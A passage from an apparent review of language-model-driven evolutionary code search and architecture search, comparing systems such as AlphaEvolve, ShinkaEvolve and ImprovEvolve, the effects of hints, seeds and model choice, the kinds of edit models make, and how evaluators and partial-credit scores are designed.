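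Gideoni and colleagues also artificially narrowed three problems. When they limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of at most 0.1, all three methods found the same total radius. They give it as 2.514, but this may be a slip for 2.541, which a 5×5 grid with a small circle in one gap achieves within the limit. In Erdős's overlap problem, the solution is a step function, which is constant on each of several intervals. With only ten steps, all methods reached 0.3824, worse than the known 0.3809. With ten steps in the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve scored 0.868 and the baselines 0.867.

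Excluding the best solutions from a space necessarily lowers the best score, so these tests mainly show that all three methods reach the limit of a small space. ShinkaEvolve led the baselines by at least 0.016 on the original version of the second autocorrelation inequality, compared with 0.001 on the ten-step version. This is a single run, but it fits the pattern from architecture search, where the search strategy had more effect in spaces with more room for improvement.

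### Asking the model for a different kind of program

In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) kept the evolutionary search the same but asked the model to write three functions instead of a complete program that outputs a solution. One function makes a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it by a given amount. A human-written loop improves several starting arrangements, keeps the best, and then repeatedly disturbs and improves it. This is a version of basin-hopping, an established way to escape solutions that small changes cannot improve.

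Kravatskiy and colleagues compared this with GigaEvo, the open-source system on which they built theirs, running each three times for 100 generations. One task was to fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible hexagon. The outer hexagon's average side length was 3.9261 with the three functions and 3.9309 with complete programs (p = 0.009). On the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, the averages were 0.9494 and 0.9430 (p = 0.049). Three runs are few, but human design apparently improved the results without any change to how the evolution selected programs. That design was itself a search algorithm, so the experiment shows only that people can usefully write part of the search into the skeleton, not that search is unimportant.

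For the hexagons, a good formulation was enough to get a competitive result without a language model. Other researchers wrote the task as a set of equations and inequalities for standard optimisation software, which reached 3.9249 (lower is better). AlphaEvolve reached 3.9301, and ImprovEvolve's best was 3.9245.

Small human edits to the evolved program led to further records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. When Kravatskiy and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make similar small adjustments, the best result for 11 hexagons worsened to 3.9270.

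### Seeds and hints

The standard ShinkaEvolve prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known total of the radii, a hint that the circles should vary in size, and a recommendation of software for calculating the radii once the centres are fixed. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one containing very little expert knowledge, starting from the same seed program. All three runs with hints found the best packing, but only one of the three without hints did. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the hints made no difference, all three runs with hints would still be among the four successful runs one time in five.

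The same hints lowered the baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to prevent mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Independent sampling did find the same packing as ShinkaEvolve within 1,000 samples when it was given a function that calculates the best radii exactly. Researchers who give their own system a carefully tuned prompt and a rival a plain one, or even the same one, could therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for that of the algorithm.

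Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, studied hints and seeds on ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling and load balancing. In a problem about copying data between several clouds at low cost, a search with a general prompt stopped improving after eight rounds. A hint to send the data along a shared tree of connections, instead of a separate path to each destination, then raised the score by 48%, while a run that kept the general prompt made no further progress. In a load-balancing problem, a hint about dividing resources proportionally raised the score by 28% after the search had similarly stalled.

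Hints can also make the results worse. When the task was to order database transactions, a suggestion to process them in batches led the search to worse designs. Without it, the search found a rule that was 30% faster. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting without hints about the solution and adding them only when progress stops.

The best seed program also depends on the problem. In a table-reordering task, the search made no useful progress from a very simple seed, but starting from the best published algorithm led to a version about three times as fast. In a task of scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that can shut down at any time, a simple rule was a better seed than a stronger published one, because the search stayed too close to the published one. Using varied seeds also helped. On the table problem, a run with varied seeds reached a score of 0.7755, while runs in which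 every population started from the best published algorithm never scored above 0.74.

### Problems where the search space was not the limit

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres for the 11-dimensional kissing problem, and mathematicians already knew one with 592. Both arrangements were in the space that Gideoni and colleagues' methods searched, but the baselines reached at most 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. A larger space would not have helped, so the difference has to come from AlphaEvolve's search, its computing budget, its models, or the hints and seeds that people gave it.

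One relevant difference is that AlphaEvolve's search programs start from the best construction found so far, whereas each program in the $20 runs had to build its arrangement from scratch within five minutes.

The 592-sphere arrangement also seems hard to reach in small steps. Kravatskiy and colleagues needed about 20 exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro to reproduce it, even though they gave the model the original paper. The unfinished versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. The team argues that an evolutionary search would probably discard such an idea long before reaching a correct implementation.

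The second autocorrelation inequality is a less clear-cut case. The goal is to find a non-negative function f that gives the highest value of

∫g² / (∫g × max g), where g = f ∗ f

If f is a probability distribution, g is the distribution of the sum of two independent draws from it. The score would be 1 if that sum were uniform. A uniform f gives a triangular g, like the distribution of the total of two dice, and scores 2/3.

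Novikov and colleagues' AlphaEvolve paper reported 0.8962 for this problem, and the later study of 67 problems reported 0.96102. Scores from other systems help to narrow down the cause:

| Source of the solution | Score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, narrowed problem | 0.868 | 10 steps |
| ShinkaEvolve, $20 budget | 0.8955 | 5 minutes per program |
| AlphaEvolve, first paper | 0.8962 | |
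| Mathematicians, 2025 | 0.94136 | |
| GigaEvo, best of three runs | 0.9478 | 20 minutes per program, newer Gemini models |
| ImprovEvolve, best of three runs | 0.9512 | Same limits and models as GigaEvo |
| AlphaEvolve, 67-problem study | 0.96102 | 50,000 steps |
| ImprovEvolve with human edits | 0.96258 | 1.6 million steps, starting from AlphaEvolve's solution |

Gideoni and colleagues' formulation of this problem puts no limit on the number of steps, so a function with 50,000 steps was always permitted. However, the number of steps that the programs could optimise in practice changed. People partly determine this number, because they set the time limits and can suggest a resolution. The model can also choose it. The program that ImprovEvolve evolved worked with up to 32,768 steps before anyone edited it. For the last improvement, an expert rewrote the program to use up to 1.6 million.

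It is unclear from these figures whether setup or search produced AlphaEvolve's rise from 0.896 to 0.961, because the runs differ in several ways. Finer functions and longer computation probably mattered a good deal. The published score of 0.94136 had also shown that much higher scores were possible, and merely knowing what was possible had a large effect on AlphaEvolve's search for Nikodym sets. GigaEvo's ordinary evolutionary search still reached 0.9478 in a formally unchanged space, so the search space did not limit the earlier systems to their low scores.

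### Evidence that search makes a difference

Novikov and colleagues removed components of AlphaEvolve one at a time and ran each version three times. On matrix multiplication, they removed evolution, the background information in the prompt, the evolution of prompts, the ability to edit the whole file, and the larger language model. On kissing numbers, they tested only the first two. They report that each component contributed significantly.

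Only some of these tests concern the search algorithm. Letting AlphaEvolve change only the loss function, for example, narrows the search space, and removing background information takes away domain knowledge. In the version without evolution, the model received the same initial program every time, much as in independent sampling. This version's poor results show that it helps to build on earlier programs, which is plausible for the matrix program because it took 15 rounds of edits. But sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs. To show that AlphaEvolve's way of selecting them matters, Novikov and colleagues would have had to compare it with picking working programs at random.

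The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. Showing the model earlier programs often helps, at least on problems that need several steps. It is less clear how much careful selection of those programs adds, and Gideoni and colleagues' results suggest that it often adds little.

Developers of newer systems claim larger benefits from better search. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report in *CODEEVOLVE* that, against OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with the same model and budget, their system had the best result on six of nine mathematical problems and the best average on six. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of the nine, although the models and budgets differed. They attribute the results to the system's components working together, since no single component was enough.

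SkyDiscover (2026), an open-source framework, reports the largest gains. It tested two new search algorithms on 172 programming problems. AdaEvolve adjusts its search according to recent progress, and EvoX rewrites its own rules for choosing earlier programs. With 100 candidates per problem, the median score was 75.5, 34% above OpenEvolve and GEPA, another open-source system, and 63% above ShinkaEvolve. A gain across 172 problems is much less likely to be luck than one across nine. SkyDiscover also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on six of eight mathematical problems, though sometimes by tiny margins, such as 2.36583237 against 2.36583213 for packing 21 circles.

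These gains are over other evolutionary systems, which can be easier to beat than simple baselines. On ALE-Bench, both simple baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems, so a system can do much better than ShinkaEvolve and still not beat repeated sampling. A limit on the number of candidates may also not count extra model calls, such as those EvoX needs to rewrite its search rules.

A comparison of the older systems found no clear winner. Cheng and colleagues, some of whom also helped to develop GEPA, ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on their ten systems problems with two models, three times each. Of the 20 combinations of problem and model, OpenEvolve did best in nine, ShinkaEvolve in eight and GEPA in six, with ties counted for each tied system. The choice of system hardly mattered on the problem of placing AI models on graphics processors. With GPT-5, the three systems averaged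 between 26.19 and 26.26, all above the published human solution's score of 21.89.

### The model as part of the search strategy

Yang and colleagues drew random networks from the DARTS space without using any knowledge of which networks were good. A language model, however, is much more likely to produce programs that make sense than ones that don't. In AutoML-Zero's simplified regression task, only one random program in 10 million beat a hand-written one, whereas independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a circle packing within 0.2% of the best known total.

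The chance of finding a good candidate in k samples is still 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, but p is now the probability that the model writes a good program in response to the prompt, regardless of how rare such programs are among all possible ones. If a better model or a useful hint raises p from one in 1,000 to one in 100, reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 300 samples instead of 3,000.

The model is part of the search strategy because it helps choose which candidate to try next. The programs it writes often contain searches of their own, and two thousand samples that each run for up to five minutes can amount to 167 hours of numerical optimisation. Gideoni and colleagues' experiments show that a complicated system for managing the model's attempts may add little to a simple one. They do not show that the whole search strategy matters little, because even their simplest baseline includes the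 model. A baseline comparable to Yang and colleagues' would draw programs without any learned preference and would almost certainly fail on these problems.

If the language model counts as part of the search strategy, changing it often changes the results. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper overall, and it beat the previously published bound for a few dollars. But on the harder Nikodym problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Novikov and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEvolve did worse at matrix multiplication when it used only a small model.

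More expensive models are not always better. Georgiev and colleagues found that some runs using only top models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas added variety. Assumpção and colleagues beat AlphaEvolve's published results on two circle-packing problems with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, at about a tenth of the cost of a leading commercial set of models. A newer model can also do poorly in a particular system. When Gideoni and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini for 300 generations, its best packing of 26 circles scored 2.541, the same as the simple grid.

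The best search algorithm may also depend on the model. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GEPA had the best result on four problems with GPT-5 but only two with Gemini 3, whereas ShinkaEvolve had the best result on three with GPT-5 and five with Gemini 3. GPT-5 wrote longer programs, averaging 461 lines against 289 for Gemini 3, and divided them into more functions. With GEPA, this seemed to help on problems that needed three or more techniques combined, while Gemini 3 did better on simpler ones. Each combination was run only three times, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

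## When models may edit any code, what do they change?

A language model that may rewrite a whole file could return any program, but it writes some programs far more often than others. In a run of 100 replies, an idea that occurs on average once in 20 replies has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once. The chance falls to just under 10% for an idea that occurs once in 1,000 replies, and to 0.1% for one that occurs once in 100,000. A run of this length is therefore very unlikely to produce the rarest ideas, even though the search space includes them.

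The model's coding tendencies could therefore act as an unwritten search space, learned from training data rather than listed by a person. The limits of this space aren't fixed, because a hint, a different seed program or a good result earlier in the run can make a rare idea common. A final score doesn't show how a run reached it, so finding out what models tend to write requires reading the programs.

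### Nine kinds of edit

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a collection of 10,672 different programs from 121 code-evolution runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used four open-source systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as circle packing, and ten were C++ problems from ALE-Bench. EvoTrace's companion software, EvoReplay, can return to a point in a run and repeat it with something changed.

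By reading a sample of edits, the team arrived at nine types:

| Type of edit | What changes | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings | A new cooling rate in an annealing search |
| Local refinement | Part of a routine that keeps its role | A bonus for boundary positions in a scoring rule |
| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm | A formula for the best graph size instead of a scan of many sizes |
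| Composition | A new component joins the old ones | An extra kind of move in a search over plans |
| Efficiency | The same result takes less computation | A partial sort instead of a full one |
| Bug fix | A hidden error disappears | A check for a function's failure signal |
| Pruning | A part of the program goes | No final optimisation phase |
| Refactor | The code's arrangement, but not its behaviour | A definition moves ahead of its first use |
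| External dependency | The program gains or loses a software library | A switch to the JAX and Optax libraries |

A language model then labelled every edit, giving about two thirds of them more than one label. The first author labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the model's labels and chose exactly the same labels as the model for 74.5% of them.

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that changed an external dependency as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. If other edits raised the score one time in five, external-dependency edits would do so nearly half the time. These types were rare. Of roughly 10,500 edits, 104 changed an external dependency, 464 improved efficiency and 1,075 changed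 the architecture.

The largest of these ratios, for external dependency, is also the least certain, because it is the only type on which the model and the human labeller did not agree well. Edits that add a new library also often add a new algorithm, so the library may not be what helped.

The odds ratios measure how often an edit raises the score, not by how much, so they don't show that tuning wastes the budget. Tuning was 32% more common among edits that set a new best score than among all edits, and 27% more common along the path to the final best program. Pelleriti and colleagues do not list architectural change among the overrepresented types in either group.

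### Deleted lines that come back

In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the matches as exact copies, but their count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Later edits restored the old line after four iterations, removed it after another four, and restored it again five iterations after that.

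The share of restored lines rose during the run in 118 of the 121 cases. Some rise is expected, because a longer run has more deleted lines to match. Returning to an old value can also make sense once the surrounding code has changed. But lines typically returned only five iterations after they were deleted, which looks more like going back and forth than reconsidering.

The format of the model's reply greatly affected what it changed. On one ALE-Bench problem, DeepSeek's reasoning model replied either with edits to the current program or with a complete new program. When it replied with edits, 20% of the changed lines were old lines with new numbers, compared with only 2% when it wrote a complete program. People choose the reply format before the run, so they can steer what a model changes without forbidding anything.

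The final best program was usually only a few edits from the seed. The median was six edits on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming problems, although each run made about 100. This is consistent with the good results of sequential sampling, which builds on earlier programs for only ten rounds before restarting.

To find out how much luck these steps involved, the team took 36 cases where a run had reached a new best score and sent the model the same prompt ten more times. Nearly all the replies ran, and nearly all were different programs from the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the gain. If a program scored 0.90 and its improved version 1.00, a repeat that scored 0.76 would be worse than the program it started from. Some shortfall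 is also inevitable, because the team chose prompts that had already produced an unusually good reply.

### Tuning the constants of a single program

Because the runs changed numbers so often, the team asked whether an ordinary tuning algorithm could have done the same work. They treat a program as a structure s and a list θ of constants, such as step sizes and numbers of restarts. For a program with structure s₀ from the middle of a run, they define the tuning gap as

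Δ(s₀) = f_evo − max f(s₀(θ)), with the maximum over all θ

where f is the score and f_evo is the best score of the whole run. A large positive gap means that the run found something that tuning this program could not.

To estimate the maximum, they asked a language model to name up to eight constants in each program and a plausible range for each constant. The median program had six constants to tune. They then tuned these with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. It had 24 evaluations and started with eight random settings.

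Tuning improved 22 of 36 mid-run programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The team also compared the tuned score with the full run's best score for 15 programs, and tuning matched or beat it for 13. In the most extreme case, a Heilbronn run ended at 0.521, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

These counts do not measure how much of a run's total gain came from tuning. The intermediate programs already contained the structural changes made up to that point, so the finding applies to the later part of a run. It suggests that the models used many replies to do what a standard method does with 24 evaluations and one model call. However, the sample was only fifteen programs, all from mathematical tasks.

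The score can also mislead. A search on ALE-Bench receives only the public score, while the contest organiser, AtCoder, judges programs on hidden tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the hidden tests, both scores had risen in nine, so fewer than a third of the runs clearly produced a better program for the contest. In another nine, the public score rose but the hidden one fell, and in the other 12 the hidden score did not change. Six of the nine falls were at most 200 rating points, and some were only one or three points, but others were large. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests despite a better public score, while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606.

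### Free code editing against 14 settings

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a public code repository, lets a language model agent improve the training script of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. The agent may change anything in train.py, including the network, optimiser, training loop and model size, but it may not change prepare.py, from which train.py imports functions. Each version of the script trains the model for five minutes on one GPU. The score is the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

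This script allows a direct comparison between editing code freely and tuning a fixed list of settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave each method 24 hours of training time, or roughly 300 full trials, and ran it three times. For the fixed space, their software collected the 14 constants with capitalized names in the script, such as depth, batch size and several learning rates. The researchers set the permitted ranges by hand.

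The classical methods included TPE and CMA-ES. TPE models how the settings of good trials differ from those of bad ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes that distribution towards the better results. The team's own hybrid, Centaur, runs CMA-ES but gives a language model the state of the search and lets it override the suggestion in 30% of trials.

| Method | What it may change | Average best score | Standard deviation |
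|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting script | – | 0.991 | – |
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Any code in the script | 0.9826 | 0.0004 |
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) | Any code in the script | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 4.6) | Any code in the script | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
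| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Free code editing did not beat the fixed space. With the strongest model, it did about as well as TPE, since the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error. Ferreira and colleagues write that the agent falls short of TPE, but three runs are too few to establish that. Weaker models did worse. The code-editing space contains every setting in the fixed space, so its best script must be at least as good. The agents either failed to find structural changes that help within five minutes of training, or found some but tuned the numerical settings less well.

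With the same training time, Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.9814 when it could rewrite the script but barely improved on the starting score when it could only choose the 14 settings. In the fixed space it stayed close to its starting point, with an average step of 0.057 from one trial to the next, compared with 1.38 for random search on the same scale. Random search also got a better result, even though 56% of its trials ran out of memory.

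In this comparison, the classical methods benefited from the hand-set ranges and from Karpathy's judgement about which constants belong at the top of the script. The language models had no tools for reading papers or analysing code, and newer models may do better. But the language models also had an advantage, because the 24 hours did not include the time they took to reply. The comparison covers only one task, with a starting script that an expert had written.

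### Language models that design networks

Language models are also used for the older task of architecture search. *EvoPrompting* (2023), an early example, used a language model to mutate and cross over the code of neural networks. Many networks written this way do not run.

Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model to change only the widths of a network's layers. Of the 220 networks it wrote, 20 passed the checks. Widening a layer requires changes to the layers that receive its output, and the model often missed some of them. A rule-based program that tracks these connections had supplied 1,129 valid variants as training examples. After one epoch of training on CIFAR-100, the model's best network reached 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25.0% for the starting population. The rule-based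 program stopped after supplying the examples, so this comparison doesn't show that the model searches better than the program.

Larger models write working code more reliably, though size alone does not explain the differences. In the autoresearch experiment, 87% to 94% of scripts from the small commercial model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed, while only 5% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of memory.

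Models also prefer familiar designs when every option is valid. *LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) searched a benchmark of 15,625 networks, with recorded accuracies and running times on six devices, for the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1's proposals clustered in a narrow range of running times. Asking for varied speeds and supplying the previous round's results spread the proposals out but left gaps. The model was choosing from a fixed list, and the pattern might differ when models write code freely.

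To counter the clustering, Zhu and colleagues split the space into six groups by number of 3×3 convolutions and had the language model search each group separately. They measured the results by hypervolume, which is how much of the possible range of accuracy and speed the networks cover and is close to 1 at best. On CIFAR-100, the full system averaged 0.978. When an ordinary evolutionary algorithm replaced the language model but kept the groups, the average was 0.843. Without the groups, the language model scored 0.516, so removing the human-designed split lowered the result more than replacing the model did.

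### Random choices inside a library of human designs

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) went further in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* and took most decisions away from the model. Their system, LLMasTool, represents a network as a tree of modules. It can alter a setting; swap, insert or delete a module; combine several modules; or repeat a kind of change that worked before. An algorithm picks the type of change and often the place and module. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, fills in the details needed to make the network run. The 1,422 modules come from four public software libraries.

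The team tested the parts of this design on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 100 candidate networks per search and one epoch of training each:

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting network, a small MobileNetV3 | 24.21% |
| Language model rewrites the code | 28.62% |
| Language model chooses changes to the tree | 33.44% |
| Full system, basic modules only | 33.21% |
| Full system, library modules | 40.78% |

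In a separate test that only allowed swapping one module for another, the search reached 29.98% accuracy when the language model chose where to make the swap and picked the new module from eight random candidates. It reached 35.58% when both choices were random and the model chose only the new module's settings. A larger language model did not help the full system either, with accuracy falling from 41.26% at 4 billion parameters to 40.78% at 8 billion and 39.97% at 32 billion.

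These figures have no error bars, and changing one setting that controls how often the algorithm explores lowered the full system's result from 40.78% to 34.72%, so gaps of a few points may be noise. Training for one epoch also favours networks that learn quickly. When the search started from a network with attention modules, which learn slowly, it removed all of them. But the full system kept its advantage with 100 epochs of training, reaching 81.72% from a starting point of 73.00%, while the model that rewrote code reached 74.96%.

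Yoshimura and colleagues also come close to running the experiment missing from the DARTS studies, which would widen the search space while keeping the training recipe fixed. They used the recipe and size limits of NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of small cell-based networks. The best network in that benchmark reaches 73.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and random search over 500 of its networks averages 71.04%. LLMasTool averaged 76.52% after 100 candidates, and a search over 500 reached 77.83%. No strategy could have found such a network in the benchmark's space, so here the restrictions lowered the best accuracy by about four points.

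It is unclear how much of those four points came from the search, because the comparison has no random search in the wider space. The wider space also contains a lot of human work. The library modules are parts of published networks, and without them the ImageNet-100 result fell by more than seven points. People no longer had to choose a short list of operations, but the search drew on a much longer list that others had built for other purposes.

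### Starting from an empty tree

In *EvoTreeNAD*, Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim to have removed the human-specified search space. Their system starts with no network and no list of operations, and it stores every network it tries in a family tree. To choose which network to develop next, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest family value until it reaches a network with room for another child. The family value is the average reward of the top few per cent among a network and its descendants, so weak descendants have little effect on it. GPT-4.1 then reads the history of the chosen network's branch and proposes a change, and gpt-oss-20b writes the code.

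EvoTreeNAD's best network had an error rate of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, and the search that found it took 0.63 GPU-days. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison is 2.08%, from ProxylessNAS. The difference is weak evidence about the search, because the earlier figures come from other publications with their own training recipes. EvoTreeNAD's best network also has 7.03 million parameters, more than any competing network whose size the paper lists. A smaller EvoTreeNAD network with 2.25 million parameters had an error rate of 2.38%.

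A more useful, controlled comparison gave each method three runs of 100 iterations, with gpt-oss-20b in both roles. EvoTreeNAD reached 97.39%, 97.26% and 97.11% accuracy. Repeated direct generation, which generates each new network from scratch, reached 96.94%, 96.59% and 96.60%. Average accuracy was 96.77% when always continuing from the best of the latest children, and 96.32% when using the average reward of the whole family. All three EvoTreeNAD runs beat all nine others. If the four methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 220.

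The search strategy mattered in this open space, where it gained 0.54 points over direct generation and eliminated about a sixth of the remaining errors. That is more than most search methods gained over random networks in Yang and colleagues' tests, and the baseline here is harder to beat because it also keeps the best of many attempts. But random DARTS networks averaged 97.03% without any search. Although the comparison is rough because the recipes and network sizes differ, it suggests that a carefully designed cell space can still supply much of what the model would otherwise have to find.

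People fixed a good deal in all these experiments, even where they supplied no seed:

| | Starting point | Data and training | Other limits and help | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzun and colleagues | A network whose layer widths may change | CIFAR-100, one epoch | 1,129 valid examples | Starting population only |
| LLM-NAS | Random networks from each group | No training; a predictor estimates accuracy | 15,625 networks in six groups | Ordinary evolution in the same groups |
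| LLMasTool | ResNet-32 or a small mobile network | Fixed recipes of 1, 100 or 200 epochs | Size limits, 1,422 modules | Random place and module in one test |
| EvoTreeNAD | None | Short training, then a fixed full recipe | Format of inputs and outputs, three kinds of proposal | Repeated generation with equal iterations |
| autoresearch | Karpathy's script | Fixed text, five minutes on one GPU | Memory limit, advice to keep code simple | Random search and classical methods with equal training time |

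### Does training data narrow the search or make it possible?

The model's biases narrow the search in some of these experiments. GPT-4.1 kept to a small part of a space of only 15,625 networks, and Qwen hardly changed the settings it was given. In LLMasTool, random swaps worked better than the model's choices. Yoshimura and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorize their training data more accurately and so have stronger biases, but the differences between their three models are too small to show this.

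But without the model's knowledge, a space as wide as all Python programs would be too large to search. AutoML-Zero's best program distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes with 84% accuracy, whereas gpt-oss-20b, with direct generation, reached almost 97% on all ten classes using at most 100 networks per run. The model had learned about convolutions and normalisation from code that people wrote. Yu and colleagues hid the datasets' names from the models, but the models had probably seen many networks for sorting small colour images into ten classes, which is a very common exercise.

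Centaur shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of the model's knowledge. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and also chose a form of attention that needs less memory. This trial set a new best score for the run. But across that run, the model's suggestions made up 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so they were no more productive than those of CMA-ES. Centaur also did equally well with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, a 27-billion-parameter model and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude Opus 4.6 gave a better result. With the weaker models, part of the benefit may come from perturbing the search, which random changes might do as well.

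Training causes both effects. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so making sensible, familiar programs more likely must make others less likely. Whether this helps depends on what else keeps the candidates valid. In LLMasTool, the tree and the libraries already ensure that most changes make sense, so the model's knowledge adds less and its bias toward familiar programs does more harm. When the model has to write a whole program, nearly all random alternatives would fail, so the same bias makes the search feasible.

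A model's preferences act as an unwritten search space, which is harder to inspect than a written one. Anyone reading the seven DARTS operations could see that self-attention was missing, but a model's preferences only show up in its samples, and they vary between models. A better test of how much these preferences exclude would use a model trained only on text from before a known invention, such as the Transformer, and measure how often a search with that model finds the invention.

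## How much depends on the evaluator, and how is it got right?

Architecture-search researchers could score networks by held-out accuracy, which was close to what they wanted, but each code-evolution problem needs its own evaluator. That evaluator must also handle more kinds of failure, because a program written by a language model can run almost any code. A DARTS cell can only help classify an image, so the usual failure in architecture search was a misleading ranking, as with weight sharing.

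A usable evaluator rejects invalid candidates, rewards partial progress, runs fast enough for thousands of trials, and produces scores that match what the user wants. These requirements can conflict. Rejecting every invalid candidate may leave no partial solutions to improve step by step, and a quick approximate check may let invalid candidates through.

Georgiev and colleagues give an example of how closely programs fit what the evaluator scores. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n×n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimum, n + 2√n − 3 tiles, for all perfect squares, but a program from one such run gave inconsistent results for other values of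 n.

### Credit for near misses

Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to look for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, and there are 21 pairs. Counting the touching pairs would be an obvious score, but most small movements would leave it unchanged. They instead minimised the sum, over all pairs, of

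(2 − dᵢⱼ)²

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j. If one pair is 2.1 apart, moving it to 2.05 doesn't change the count but cuts the pair's contribution from 0.01 to 0.0025. The sum is zero only if all the cylinders touch.

With this score, AlphaEvolve brought the sum for seven cylinders down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, but it could not get below 0.003 for eight. This fits the fact that seven cylinders have 22 adjustable numbers to meet 21 conditions, while eight have only 26 to meet 28. A sum of 10⁻²³ does not prove that seven is possible, but other mathematicians had already proved it. Rounding errors can make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch, so Georgiev and colleagues also required every contact to lie within a cube with sides of length 100. They say that scoring by distance made the search faster and more successful, but they give no figures for scoring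 by count.

Finding the right amount of partial credit can take some discussion. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation between a mathematician using AlphaEvolve and a member of its team. The mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts, like a plane through a solid, in any number of dimensions) as possible. The search found an easy solution and then stalled, because the score didn't show whether a new idea was any closer to needing one fewer hyperplane.

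The mathematician suggested partial scores, and the team member proposed that five hyperplanes that cut almost all the edges should score higher than six that each cut a sixth of them. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all. In response, the team member suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search move through incomplete solutions but still rank complete ones first.

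To see why the size of the penalty matters, suppose the search minimises h + λm, where h is the number of hyperplanes, m is the number of missed edges and λ is the penalty for each missed edge.

| Candidate | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hyperplanes, no missed edges | 6 | 6 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 1 missed edge | 5.1 | 7 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 5 missed edges | 5.5 | 15 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 20 missed edges | 7 | 45 |

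With the low penalty, five hyperplanes that miss an edge score better than a complete set of six, so the search may end with an incomplete set. With any penalty λ above 1, a complete set always has the best possible score. If h hyperplanes miss m edges, they score h + λm. One more hyperplane can cut any missed edge, so adding at most m hyperplanes completes the set and gives a better score of at most h + m. Missing one edge still scores better than missing 20, so the score still shows whether the search is making progress.

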